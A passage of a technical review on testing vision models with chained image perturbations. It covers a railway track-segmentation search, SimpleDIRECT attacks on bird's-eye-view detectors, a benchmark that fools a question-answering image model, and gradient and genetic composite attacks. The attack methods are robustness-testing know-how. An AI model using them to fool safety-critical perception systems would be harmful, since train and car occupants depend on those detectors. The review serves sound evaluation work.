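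Each search also chose its chain using the same images that supplied the final figure. If a chain's effect varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.25, its mean over 97 images has a standard error of about 0.025. The best of 5,000 independent and equally harmful chains would then look about 0.09 more harmful than it is. Chains in one search resemble each other, which should reduce this overestimate. But the images are also related, because RailSem19 has about 16 per video sequence. The 97 images of snow with a wiper might come from as few as six or seven sequences, and a chain chosen for its effect on those may do less harm on others.

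The central result still holds. On 309 real photographs, a permitted chain lowered this U-net's mean IoU by 0.65, which demonstrates the failure without needing a baseline. The worst permitted chain would lower it by at least that much on those images. The gap between night scenes and yellow fields is also too large to attribute to chance. Part of it may come from the training data, because night scenes and tunnels make up less than 4% of the dataset.

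Falsification also needs a requirement, but the paper gives no figure for one. If the mean IoU may fall by at most 0.40, five clusters fail. With a limit of 0.20, eleven fail, and with a limit of 0.05, all 30 fail.

### Controls that would separate strength, combination and order

The following tests would fill most of these gaps. The times are for one cluster of 300 images.

1. Score every smaller subset of the chain's six perturbations, keeping the strengths and the order that the search found. There are 62 of them, which take 16 minutes. The six single perturbations show what strength does alone, and the larger subsets show which combination the failure needs.
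2. Score the full chain in the other 719 possible orders, which takes three hours.
3. Give random search the same 5,000 evaluations, and run a pairwise suite within the same limits. This takes about 22 hours.
4. Repeat the original search with new random seeds, at 21 hours per run.
5. Score the final chain on video sequences that played no part in the search or in the U-net's training. Splitting by sequence matters because neighbouring frames of one film are too alike to count as new images.

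Here is what the first two tests might show for two invented clusters, both with a deterioration of 0.40:

| Mean deterioration | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single perturbation | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Sum of the six tested alone | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| All six together, average over all orders | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| All six in the order found | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In cluster A, one perturbation accounts for nearly all of the effect, and a severity grid for that cluster would have found it. In cluster B, combining the perturbations adds 0.10 to the sum of their separate effects, and their order adds another 0.16, so someone testing perturbations one at a time would not have expected the 0.40 found there.

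The second test slightly favours the order the search found, because the search tuned the perturbation strengths for that order. Retuning them for a few other orders before comparing would make the test fairer.

Otte and colleagues also propose adding perturbed images from the worst clusters to the training data, but they don't report trying this. A test of it would also need a control, because in Volpi and Murino's street-scene experiment, training on random chains protected the model almost as well as training on chains found by a search.

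The paper refers to Oswan's 2023 master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich for more details, and the thesis may contain some of these comparisons. No published follow-up seems to include them.

### The safe.trAIn project

The experiment belonged to safe.trAIn, a publicly funded German project on AI for driverless regional trains. Siemens led it with 16 partners and a total budget of about €23 million, according to RailTarget, a rail news site. The project ended in March 2025, three months later than planned, partly because test data arrived late.

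A driverless train has to know where its own track runs before it can judge whether a person or a fallen tree is in the way. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß explain in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report, that the project's prototype used a camera-based track detector to mark out the danger zone ahead. They don't say whether that detector is the U-net from the experiment.

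The project's safety target was a failure probability of 1%, where failure probability is one minus recall, or the share of real obstacles that the system misses. Meller and colleagues cite the same figure as the error probability of a human driver. The target is unrelated to the 1% limit on each perturbation. The railway results can't show whether a system meets the target, because they measure lost track pixels, through the fall in IoU, rather than missed obstacles.

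Meller and colleagues list "Data-Driven Verification", presumably this search, among 20 metrics that the project identified and implemented. They put it under robustness, and the list includes no results.

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, describe how the project tried to build a safety case from such evidence. They consider 22 concerns about AI and count lack of robustness among those that existing methods can address. For robustness tests, they cite a general survey and do not mention the railway search. They also say that setting a pass mark for a metric takes expert judgement, because its effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear. Setting a pass mark for IoU under perturbation would be difficult for the same reason.

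Two of the concerns that the project could not show to be under control are directly relevant to the search: unreliability in corner cases and the gap between synthetic and real data. Zeller and Schnitzer want methods that identify the corner cases of a train's operating conditions, so that developers can show the model performs well enough on them. The railway search finds one bad chain for each kind of scene, which is useful but far from a full list of corner cases. Software generated the rain, snow and fog in the experiment, so a network that loses the track in synthetic rain may do better or worse in real rain.

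## Searching the parameters of a single transformation: bird's-eye-view detectors

The railway search covered the perturbations, their order and their strengths together. If the tester fixes the perturbation in advance, only its parameters need to be searched. In *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of search on ten detectors meant for self-driving cars.

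A bird's-eye-view detector takes pictures from cameras around a car and places each object it finds as a box on a map of the ground. The pictures come from nuScenes, a public driving dataset in which each frame consists of six images, one per camera. The search sets the parameters separately for each image:

| Perturbation | Parameters per image | Parameters per frame | Limits in the main tests |
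|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift | hue, saturation, brightness | 18 | hue ±54°, saturation and brightness ±0.3 |
| Geometric transformation | horizontal and vertical scaling and shifting | 24 | 10% of the image size |
| Motion blur | angle and direction | 12 | fixed window of 9 pixels |

Each search uses only one row of this table. It can scale and shift an image together, or change its hue, saturation and brightness together, but it never blurs an image and also changes its colour. The search doesn't vary the order of these changes either, since a single matrix does both the scaling and the shifting, and hue, saturation and brightness are separate channels. The experiment therefore tests how much harm one type of degradation can do at its worst settings, without chaining different types together.

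It also runs a new search for every frame, whereas the railway search looked for one chain that harms a whole cluster of images.

### Replacing a score that jumps

The usual score for such detectors is mean average precision (mAP). It runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both how many real objects the detector finds and how many of its boxes are false alarms. In nuScenes, a predicted box counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance τ of the true centre, measured on the ground plane.

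This makes mAP a poor target for a search. Suppose τ is 2 metres and a stronger perturbation moves a predicted car from 0.4 to 1.9 metres away from its true position. The box still counts as correct, so the score doesn't show that the search is close to a failure. At 2.1 metres the box no longer matches and the score changes abruptly.

Wang and colleagues replace mAP with a sum of capped distances. For each true box v, let d(v) be the distance to the nearest predicted box of the same class. The search maximises

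L = sum over all true boxes v of min( d(v), τ )

Here is a made-up example with two cars and τ = 2 metres:

| Image | Distance for car 1 | Distance for car 2 | L | Cars found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Perturbation P | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Perturbation Q | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1 |

L rises under P even though the detector still finds both cars, which indicates that the search is moving in a harmful direction. Because of the cap, pushing car 2 from 2.6 to 20 metres away would not raise L, so the search has to raise it through car 1 instead.

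The example also shows a weakness in the search, which ranks P above Q although only Q makes the detector lose a car. L also leaves out false alarms because it sums only over real objects. A perturbation that makes the detector report an extra car in an empty lane would not raise L.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the number of correct boxes generally fell as L rose. They also tried a version that rewarded lower confidence in the matched boxes, but it left fewer correct boxes in only one of eight settings.

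### Cutting the parameter box into thirds

Wang and colleagues base their search on DIRECT, an algorithm from 1993 whose name is short for "dividing rectangles". Jones and Martins (2020), in *The DIRECT algorithm*, describe it for finding a minimum. For a maximum it works like this:

1. Rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1, so that the permitted settings fill a box with sides of length 1. Score the setting at the centre.
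2. Along each of the box's longest sides, score two more points, a third of the side's length either way from the centre.
3. Cut the box into thirds along those sides, so that every scored point becomes the centre of its own smaller box. Start with the side that gave the best score, which leaves the best points in the largest boxes.
4. Pick out the promising boxes among all those made so far, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each until the budget runs out.

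To decide which boxes are promising, DIRECT considers how high the score could be elsewhere in each box. Let f be the score at the centre and d the distance from there to a corner. If the score can't change by more than K per unit of distance, then no setting in the box can score above f + K × d. The right value of K is unknown, so DIRECT selects every box that has the highest bound for at least one value of K. (The bound must also beat the best score so far by a small margin, to stop the search from dividing tiny boxes for negligible gains.)

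| Box | f | d | Bound at K = 10 | Bound at K = 25 | Bound at K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.1 | **31** | 32.5 | 34 |
| B | 27 | 0.3 | 30 | **34.5** | 39 |
| C | 20 | 0.5 | 25 | 32.5 | **40** |
| D | 24 | 0.3 | 27 | 31.5 | 36 |

DIRECT would divide A, B and C in the same round. Dividing A refines a setting that is already harmful, while dividing C explores a large, mostly untested region. D never has the highest bound, because B is the same size and scores better.

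For colour and geometry, the centre of the starting box is the unaltered frame, and the search approaches full strength in steps. With brightness limited to ±0.3, DIRECT tests ±0.2 after the first cut and can test ±0.27 after the second, but it never reaches ±0.3 because it scores only the centres of boxes. This is a disadvantage when the worst setting is the strongest one.

The number of parameters is a bigger problem. With 24 of them, DIRECT's first division takes 48 evaluations (runs of the detector on one frame), and each changes only one parameter of one image. Reaching a setting that differs from the centre in all 24 takes at least 24 successive divisions. Jones and Martins write that DIRECT usually performs well with up to six variables and is less competitive with more.

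### What SimpleDIRECT changes

DIRECT can waste many evaluations. In an example from Jones and Martins, the original algorithm needs 14,492 evaluations to minimise the sum 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ to within 1%, while a version that ignores ties between boxes and cuts only one side at a time needs 192.

SimpleDIRECT, the variant by Wang and colleagues, also divides fewer boxes. It considers only the best-scoring box of each size and drops one of DIRECT's tests for comparing boxes of different sizes. If more than R boxes remain, it ranks them by

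I = f + 0.5 × δ × k

where δ is the box's longest side and k is the steepest slope measured between its centre and the neighbouring points. It divides the top R − 1 boxes and the largest one. DIRECT allows for every possible K, while this formula uses a slope that the search has actually observed near the box.

Suppose box A scores 30, with δ = 1/9 and k = 18, and box B scores 27, with δ = 1/3 and k = 30. Then I is 31 for A and 32 for B, so B comes first despite its lower score, because it is larger and the score changes faster around it.

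The idea of recording slopes comes from GeoRobust, an earlier method that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks*. On the same task, fooling five image classifiers by rotating, scaling and shifting pictures, SimpleDIRECT's success rate was at most 0.25 percentage points higher than DIRECT's. It was about a second faster per image, for instance 3.9 seconds instead of 5.0 for ResNet50.

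### What the guarantee requires

DIRECT and SimpleDIRECT both divide one of the largest boxes in every round, so the boxes shrink everywhere and the search eventually comes as close as desired to every permitted setting. If the score is continuous near the best setting, the search also comes as close as desired to the highest possible score. DIRECT is deterministic, so a second run gives the same result, whereas the railway search's differential evolution depends on random draws.

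But "eventually" can be a very long time. Wang and colleagues cite a bound on the gap between the best score found after T rounds and the true maximum:

gap < K × (T + 1)^(−1/n)

Here n is the number of parameters and K is the fastest rate at which the score can change. With n = 24, the bound after 50 rounds is still 85% of K, and halving it takes about 17 million times as many rounds, so the guarantee has no practical value for a search of 2,000 evaluations. If such a search finds no failures, that is little more proof that none exist than if a genetic algorithm had found none.

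The bound also requires the score to be continuous. Wang and colleagues cite proofs of continuity for the geometric transformation and the steps of motion blur, and assume it for small colour shifts. But their objective can jump even if the image changes smoothly. If the detector relabels a car as a truck, the nearest box of the right class may be much further away, and that car's term can jump from 0.3 metres to the cap.

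Searching over the order of perturbations as well would make jumps in the score unavoidable, because with sorting keys an arbitrarily small change can swap two perturbations. No finite K can account for such a jump, so the bound on the gap no longer holds, and the score at a box's centre may be no guide to scores elsewhere in the box. The search would still reach every order eventually, because each order fills some region of the parameter space, but this amounts to trying them all.

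Jones and Martins mention a revised DIRECT that accepts integer variables. This version suits the width of a blur window, but not the choice of perturbation, because perturbations have no natural order. A tester could instead run a separate search for each of the 720 possible orderings of six perturbations, but at 2,000 evaluations per search, that would take 1.44 million evaluations for a single frame.

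### Gains over random search

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on five frames and two versions of a detector called PETR, allowing each search up to 2,000 evaluations. The versions differ in their backbone (ResNet50 or VoVNet), the part of the network that extracts features from the images. The table gives the average number of correct boxes left per frame, with ResNet50 first and VoVNet second. Lower numbers mean a more harmful perturbation.

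| Method | Colour | Scaling and shifting | Motion blur | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 38.4 / 36.4 | 38.4 / 36.4 | 38.4 / 36.4 | – |
| All parameters at maximum | 28.8 / 31.0 | 19.2 / 13.4 | 36.0 / 30.4 | – |
| All parameters at minimum | 23.4 / 27.2 | 21.4 / 23.4 | 36.2 / 31.0 | – |
| Random search | 24.4 / 27.6 | 19.6 / 10.8 | 23.6 / 9.8 | 8.2 / 7.6 |
| DIRECT | 24.0 / 27.2 | 13.8 / 9.4 | 22.4 / 7.0 | 9.5 / 7.8 |
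| Bayesian optimisation | 19.8 / 24.8 | 15.6 / 7.6 | 23.2 / 9.6 | 55.1 / 29.0 |
| SimpleDIRECT, R = 3 | 23.2 / 26.0 | 14.4 / 7.2 | 21.4 / 7.0 | 9.6 / 7.8 |

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next setting. It found the most harmful colour shifts but took about four to six times as long as SimpleDIRECT because fitting that model is slow with so many parameters.

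SimpleDIRECT beat random search in all six comparisons, but random search achieved 78% to 92% of SimpleDIRECT's reduction in correct boxes. Most of the reduction therefore comes from trying many settings, and the choice of algorithm adds less.

For colour, the search adds little. Setting every parameter to its minimum leaves 23.4 correct boxes with ResNet50, and SimpleDIRECT leaves 23.2, a difference of one box over five frames. DIRECT leaves 24.0, slightly worse than the fixed setting, although its L is higher (45.9 against 43.4). As in the two-car example, a higher value of the substitute objective does not correspond to fewer correct boxes here.

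The results of SimpleDIRECT and DIRECT are also close. They differ by 0 to 11 boxes across the five frames, and DIRECT does better on one. Wang and colleagues also chose R = 3 using the same frames.

### Ten detectors

For the main benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran SimpleDIRECT with up to 2,500 evaluations on the validation images of a small nuScenes subset. These are the resulting mAP scores:

| Detector | No perturbation | Colour | Scaling and shifting | Motion blur |
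|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, small | 0.189 | 0.108 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| BEVFormer, base | 0.319 | 0.187 | 0.131 | 0.180 |
| PETR, ResNet50 | 0.298 | 0.095 | 0.113 | 0.104 |
| PETR, VoVNet 800 | 0.341 | 0.155 | 0.069 | 0.010 |
| PETR, VoVNet 1600 | 0.380 | 0.184 | 0.105 | 0.093 |
| PolarFormer, ResNet101 | 0.367 | 0.282 | 0.149 | 0.229 |
| PolarFormer, VoVNet | 0.429 | 0.329 | 0.119 | 0.272 |
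| DETR3D | 0.313 | 0.227 | 0.129 | 0.169 |
| ORA3D | 0.359 | 0.276 | 0.127 | 0.199 |
| BEVDet | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Wang and colleagues call PolarFormer the most robust detector, judging by the mAP that remains under perturbation. One of its two versions scores highest in every column, but part of that lead comes from a higher starting score. Under colour shifts, both versions keep 77% of their original mAP, as does ORA3D. Under scaling and shifting, the VoVNet version keeps only 28%, while DETR3D keeps 41%. PolarFormer's advantage is clearest under motion blur, where its versions keep 62% to 63% and ORA3D keeps 55%.

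The scaling and shifting scores also need careful interpretation because the true boxes are positions on the ground and don't move with the image. Enlarging an image by 10% makes a car 30 metres away look as if it were about 27 metres away. A detector that relies on apparent size would place it almost 3 metres too close, even if it recognised the car perfectly. The paper doesn't mention correcting the camera data to match. Without that correction, the test measures how well the detector tolerates a wrongly calibrated camera, which is useful to know but different from whether it can see the car.

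BEVDet's zeros are the most striking result. Wang and colleagues write that BEVDet had shown considerable resistance to random corruption, citing *RoboBEV*, a benchmark by Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023). *RoboBEV* applies eight corruptions at three severity levels and measures the share of a detector's original score that remains. It uses a nuScenes score that is broader than mAP but includes it.

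The figures only partly support that description. Under motion blur, the four versions of BEVDet keep 53% to 69%, about as much as the other detectors in the table above. But they average only 46% to 56% over all eight corruptions, while the versions of those other detectors in the main results average 59% to 71%. In the dark, BEVDet keeps 12% to 37%. The grid results had therefore already shown that BEVDet was fragile, though far from failing completely.

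An exact zero under all three perturbations is still surprising. Wang and colleagues suggest that the image alterations used to train BEVDet may have weakened it, but they don't test this or report a random search for BEVDet. A simple control would be to run BEVDet's input images through the colour software with every parameter set to "no change". If mAP stays at 0.300, the zeros are less likely to come from a software fault.

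Image size may contribute to the blur result. If the software blurs images after resizing them for the detector, a 9-pixel blur covers a larger part of a smaller image. This would fit the results for the two VoVNet versions of PETR, where the low-resolution one falls to 0.010 and the high-resolution one only to 0.093. In the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, BEVDet uses smaller images than PETR.

Wang and colleagues also tested two detectors on the full validation set of 6,019 frames. At about ten minutes per frame, searching every frame would take six weeks for each detector and perturbation. They therefore searched only the first and 21st frames of each scene, 300 in total, and reused each result on the frames that followed. The score of PolarFormer with VoVNet fell from 0.500 to between 0.014 and 0.021. The best of five random attempts on each frame left it at 0.429 or higher, but this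 is a weak baseline because the search may have used thousands of attempts.

These results are hard to reconcile with the smaller benchmark, where PolarFormer kept 0.329 under colour shifts. Perturbations reused from an earlier frame did far more harm here than perturbations tuned to each frame did in that benchmark, although they should usually do less. The two tests used different frames, but the paper doesn't explain the gap. Until it is explained, PolarFormer can safely be called "most robust" only within the smaller benchmark.

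### An image-by-image search on newer models

*VisualJevBench* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar search on Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about an image with a probability, a choice, a score or a box around an object. The benchmark has 800 images with four questions each. It alters the images in four ways: adding misleading text, adding false evidence such as fake annotations, highlighting the wrong object, and changing the geometry. Only the geometric changes, which cover rotation, perspective and mirroring, resemble the perturbations discussed so far. The search can combine these three operations, but only in a fixed order.

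The search starts with preset parameter values and ranks them by how many answers they turn from right to wrong. It breaks ties by how close the other answers are to failing, measured for boxes as 1 − IoU. It creates new candidates by changing one or two parameters, combining two good candidates, or trying values far from earlier ones. An alteration counts as a success only if Jev answers wrongly at least twice in up to three attempts. For questions about boxes, Zeng and colleagues move the correct box along with the image.

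This table shows the share of originally correct answers that geometric changes turned wrong, in percent:

| Type of answer | Fixed parameters | Search for each image | One setting for all, on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 27.4 | 39.3 | 27.6 |
| Choice | 29.3 | 52.2 | 36.8 |
| Score | 24.5 | 41.5 | 28.8 |
| Box | 55.1 | 69.6 | 70.4 |

The second column can't be lower than the first, because the search keeps every success of the fixed parameters and adds its own. A better test is to remove the search's feedback while keeping the same query limit. The average success rate over all four kinds of alteration then falls from 50.8% to 38.6%, barely above the 36.1% for fixed parameters. Feedback therefore matters more here than the choice of algorithm did for the two PETR detectors, perhaps because the search averages only 7.2 queries per image, which gives random guesses few chances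 to succeed.

For the last column, Zeng and colleagues chose one setting on training images and applied it unchanged to new ones. For boxes, this setting did as well as a separate search for each image, though the two figures may come from different sets of images. A tester interested in how well a model locates objects might therefore need only one search for a whole dataset, as in the railway experiment. For the other three types of answer, searching image by image found clearly more failures.

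## Learning the order with gradients: composite attacks

The searches described so far either fix the order of the perturbations or vary it along with everything else, so they don't show how much the order contributes. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) compared attacks in random order with attacks in an order chosen to do the most harm. Its method uses the model's gradients to tune each perturbation's strength and to choose the order, so it is not black-box.

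Their chains make five visible changes to images from CIFAR-10, ImageNet or SVHN. They rotate the image by up to 10° either way, change brightness by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and set contrast and saturation to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the original. Hue can move anywhere on the colour wheel, so a red car may turn green. A second version adds a pixel-level attack, which shifts each colour value by at most 8/255 (4/255 on ImageNet).

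The attack uses every perturbation in its set once and tunes them one after another. For each, it takes up to ten steps in the direction that raises the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. When it tunes contrast, each step is 0.075. The attack stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer.

### Turning an order into a matrix

Hsiung and colleagues give the order a slope by writing it as a matrix, with a row for each position in the chain and a column for each perturbation. With brightness in the first column and contrast in the second, the two orders are

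brightness first: (1, 0), (0, 1)

contrast first: (0, 1), (1, 0)

The scheduler also allows fractions, as long as every row and every column sums to one. For two perturbations, such a matrix has the rows (z, 1 − z) and (1 − z, z). At each position, the scheduler applies both perturbations to the current image and mixes the results with the weights in that row. If B is brightness, C is contrast and x is the image, then

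first mixture: m = z × B(x) + (1 − z) × C(x)

second mixture: (1 − z) × B(m) + z × C(m)

The second mixture changes smoothly with z, so it has a slope. Take a pixel of value 0.5, let B add 0.2 and let C multiply by 0.7:

| z | After the first position | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (brightness first) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.546 |
| 0 (contrast first) | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Suppose the loss rises by 0.02 whenever this pixel darkens by 0.01. Brightness first is then the more harmful order. Starting from z = 0.5, the scheduler finds it as follows:

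1. Compute the slope of the loss for each entry of the matrix. The slopes are (−1.19, −0.595) in the first row and (−1.45, −0.735) in the second.
2. Add the slopes to the matrix and take the exponential of each entry, which makes them all positive: (0.50, 0.91) and (0.39, 0.79).
3. Divide each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeat. This procedure, Sinkhorn normalisation, leads to (0.515, 0.485) and (0.485, 0.515).
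4. Round the matrix to an order. Brightness has the larger weight in the first row and contrast in the second, so brightness goes first.

After step 2, contrast has the larger number in both rows, because applying contrast twice would darken the pixel the most, to 0.245. Step 3 rules out using contrast twice, since its weights over the two positions must sum to one.

In longer chains, rounding each row to its largest weight can pick the same perturbation twice. If the rows are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), the first perturbation has the largest weight in two of them. Hsiung and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm, which avoids this by picking one entry from each row and column so that their sum is as large as possible. In this example it picks the first perturbation, then the second, then the third.

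For six perturbations, one mixed image takes 36 applications of a perturbation, while trying every order means running 720 chains. But no real chain produces the mixed image. At z = 0.5, the value 0.546 is the average of four chains, including one that applies brightness twice and one that applies contrast twice, so the slope can point towards an order that isn't the worst. The update also partly undoes earlier updates. As printed in the paper, it moves z from 0.9 to 0.69 even if the loss no longer depends on the order.

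### What the gradients require

The software gets the slopes in step 1 by tracing the loss back through the model to the mixed image and, for every row except the last, through the later perturbations too. The tester therefore needs the model's weights and differentiable perturbations. Hsiung and colleagues built their rotation on Kornia, a library of differentiable image operations, and the leaderboard they describe in their code repository, *Composite-Adv*, assumes full knowledge of the model.

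This is impossible when only the model's predictions are available, or when the rain is drawn with ordinary code. Someone could write a smooth version of the rain, but they would then be testing the model on that version instead of the original.

Mixing images also causes a problem for segmentation models such as the railway U-net. A mixture of 60% warped and 40% unwarped image shows two faint copies of the track, and neither the warped nor the unwarped mask is right for both. The scheduler also only orders a fixed set of perturbations, whereas the railway search had to choose six out of twelve. Differential evolution with sorting keys avoids these problems because it only scores actual chains, not mixtures.

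### How much the learned order added

Attack success is the share of originally correct answers that the attack turns wrong. Hsiung and colleagues report that learning the order raised it by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet. These are percentage points: averaging the differences in their tables over all models, with and without the pixel attack, gives 8.95 and 6.93. Here are the success rates for a selection of models, in percent:

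| Dataset and training | Five visible, random order | Five visible, learned order | With pixel attack, random order | With pixel attack, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 37.4 | 53.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel attacks | 63.8 | 75.5 | 87.6 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10, composite attacks | 15.2 | 19.8 | 63.5 | 77.1 |
| ImageNet, standard | 59.1 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet, pixel attacks | 77.6 | 85.6 | 88.7 | 95.5 |
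| ImageNet, composite attacks | 27.8 | 34.6 | 69.1 | 80.3 |
| SVHN, standard | 17.8 | 28.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| SVHN, pixel attacks | 47.6 | 61.6 | 75.0 | 88.2 |
| SVHN, composite attacks | 8.5 | 11.4 | 60.3 | 71.3 |

Learning the order helps even without the pixel attack. With only the five visible changes, the gain averages 10.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.4 on ImageNet. With the pixel attack included, it is 7.9 and 5.5, partly because the models with standard training already fail on every image when the attacks run in random order.

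Learning the order accounts for about a fifth of the total drop in accuracy. The standard ImageNet model classifies 76.1% of the original images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 31.2% after five visible changes in random order and to 20.6% when the order is learned.

The paper compares random and learned order only for chains of five and six. For shorter chains, it gives accuracy in the learned order as the chain grows:

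| Perturbations on ImageNet | Standard training | Trained on composite attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 50.9 | 51.0 |
| + saturation | 45.8 | 48.2 |
| + rotation | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| + brightness | 25.8 | 42.2 |
| + contrast | 21.1 | 38.9 |
| + pixel attack | 0.0 | 11.8 |

These falls don't measure the effect of order. They also mix the effect of adding perturbations with the effect of increasing total strength, because each perturbation keeps its full range in a longer chain. *NAPPure* (2025), a study of how to defend classifiers, instead reduces the strength of each perturbation when it combines four of them, to avoid changing the image's meaning too much.

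### Is it really the order?

Hsiung and colleagues repeated the six-step attack on CIFAR-10 with ten different starting points and found the learned order significantly more harmful than a random order for every model. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the learned order might have had more attempts. It gets up to five rounds per image, and the paper doesn't say how many the random order gets. The pseudocode runs both in the same loop and draws a new random order each round, which suggests they get the same number.

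If the random version had only one round, extra attempts could explain much of the learned order's gain. If one attempt succeeds on 37.4% of images, two independent attempts would succeed on 61%, more than the learned order's 53.6%. Attempts on the same image are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the gap between 37.4% and 53.6% is small enough that extra attempts could still matter.

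Most of the five visible changes also commute when their strengths are fixed, so order alone should have little effect. Rotation moves pixels, while hue, saturation, brightness and contrast recolour them, so rotation's place in the order matters mainly at the image's edges. Any two of the four colour changes commute as long as no value hits its upper or lower limit, except brightness and contrast. Swapping those two changes a pixel by at most 0.06, the gap between 0.49 and 0.55 in the example above.

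Pixel values do hit their limits in bright and dark areas, so order has some further effect. But order probably matters mostly because it changes the strengths, since the attack tunes each perturbation on an image that already contains the earlier ones. When Hsiung and colleagues instead tuned all the strengths together for each order, the attack became weaker overall, and the average gain from learning the order of the five visible changes on CIFAR-10 fell from 10.1 points to 6.1.

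A tester could isolate the effect of order by fixing the strengths that the attack found and applying them in all 120 orders. The railway study lacked a similar control. *CARBEN*, the team's online demonstration, shows how the attack order affects an image, but measuring the effect requires a whole test set.

Swapping two perturbations is a more direct test. On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues applied the pixel attack either after or before one visible change. This table shows how much higher the success rate was, in points, with the pixel attack last:

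| Visible change | Trained on pixel attacks | Trained on composite attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| Saturation | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Rotation | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Brightness | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| Contrast | 9.4 | 6.7 |

The likely reason is that a pixel attack applied last fits the final image exactly, while a later change can make it less effective. Lowering the contrast to 0.7, for example, shrinks the attack's pattern by 30%, much as a blur weakens noise already in the image. The test is good evidence that order matters for pixel attacks, but weak evidence about blur and rain because it includes no pair of visible changes.

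### Training on composite attacks

Hsiung and colleagues also trained models on the attacked images, starting from models that already resisted pixel attacks. The comparison separates what strength and order contribute. These are accuracies in percent for the larger of their two CIFAR-10 networks, with both attacks using the learned order:

| Training | Original images | Five visible changes | With pixel attack |
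|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.0 | 29.9 | 0.0 |
| Pixel attacks only | 84.9 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| Random strengths, random order | 85.4 | 47.5 | 9.8 |
| Tuned strengths, random order | 83.4 | 67.8 | 20.1 |
| Tuned strengths, learned order | 83.2 | 66.7 | 21.9 |

A model trained on tuned strengths scores 20 points higher against visible changes than one trained on random strengths. Part of this gain may come from variety, because the tuned images were new at each training step while the random ones were made in advance. Learning the order as well makes the model slightly worse against visible changes and slightly better against the full attack, and nearly doubles the training time, from 28 to 55 hours on eight GPUs. Hsiung and colleagues used random order for ImageNet to save time.

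Training on pixel attacks alone leaves the model far more vulnerable to visible changes than standard training does.

### A genetic search over attack sequences

In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) used a genetic algorithm, NSGA-II, rather than gradients to choose the order of the steps. It searches for sequences that leave the model with low accuracy and need little computation. As in the railway study, the goal is one sequence for a whole dataset. However, most of the steps are pixel attacks, and many of these follow the model's gradient and compute a new pattern for every image.

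The experiment closest to chains of visible degradation used a task with only two classes, birds and bicycles. Each of the three steps could be one of 17 ImageNet-C-type corruptions at the lowest severity, a combined rotation and shift, a pixel attack called SPSA, or a step that does nothing. There were therefore 20³ = 8,000 possible sequences. The strengths were fixed, so the search covered only the choice of steps and their order.

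The two best publicly ranked defences withstood nearly every attack applied alone, yet their accuracy fell to around zero under the sequences that the search found. Tests of single perturbations would miss these failures. But all five strong sequences that Mao and colleagues illustrate end with SPSA, for instance contrast, fog, SPSA. They fit the finding that a pixel attack does more harm when it comes last, though confirming this would require testing the same steps in other orders. They also don't show that contrast and fog would defeat the defences without SPSA.

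Mao and colleagues compared methods of searching for sequences of pixel attacks against a CIFAR-10 model. The best of 100 random sequences reduced the model's accuracy to 52.1%, and the genetic algorithm reduced it to 49.2%. The genetic algorithm evaluated about 400 sequences, so part of its lead may come from trying more of them. Random search did worse than the best single attack in the pool, which reduced accuracy to 50.1%.

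They searched on 4,000 training images and measured the result on 10,000 test images, so their figures aren't biased by choosing and scoring a chain on the same images. The sequence also worked on SVHN, where it left a model with 55.9% accuracy. A new search on SVHN lowered this only to 55.7%.

A follow-up, *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design* (2022), adds local search to the same genetic algorithm and scores candidates on the whole dataset only in a second stage. The railway search could similarly score early candidates on 60 of 300 images. This would cut the time spent scoring them by four-fifths, but chains that happen to suit those 60 images would sometimes survive.

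### From single images to one chain for all

Hsiung and colleagues tune the strengths separately for each image, whereas a railway chain has one order and one set of strengths for a whole cluster. How much a learned order would still help under this restriction depends on whether images in the same cluster have the same worst order.

Suppose 100 images each fail in only one of two orders. A random order defeats about 50 of them, and choosing the right order for each image defeats all 100. A single chain also defeats all 100 if every image fails in the same order, but if the images are split evenly between the two orders, it defeats only 50, no better than a random order. The average gains of 9 and 7 points are compatible with either case. In training, Hsiung and colleagues used one order for a whole batch of images but still tuned the strengths for each image.

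Order could matter more on the railway images, because blur, noise, rain and zoom commute much less than hue and saturation do. Swapping blur and noise alone can change the amount of noise threefold. We can't convert 9 points of attack success into an expected loss of IoU, though, because a slight change of colour can turn a correct classification into a wrong one, while IoU falls gradually as the model loses pixels of the track.

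## Predicting long combinations from tests of pairs

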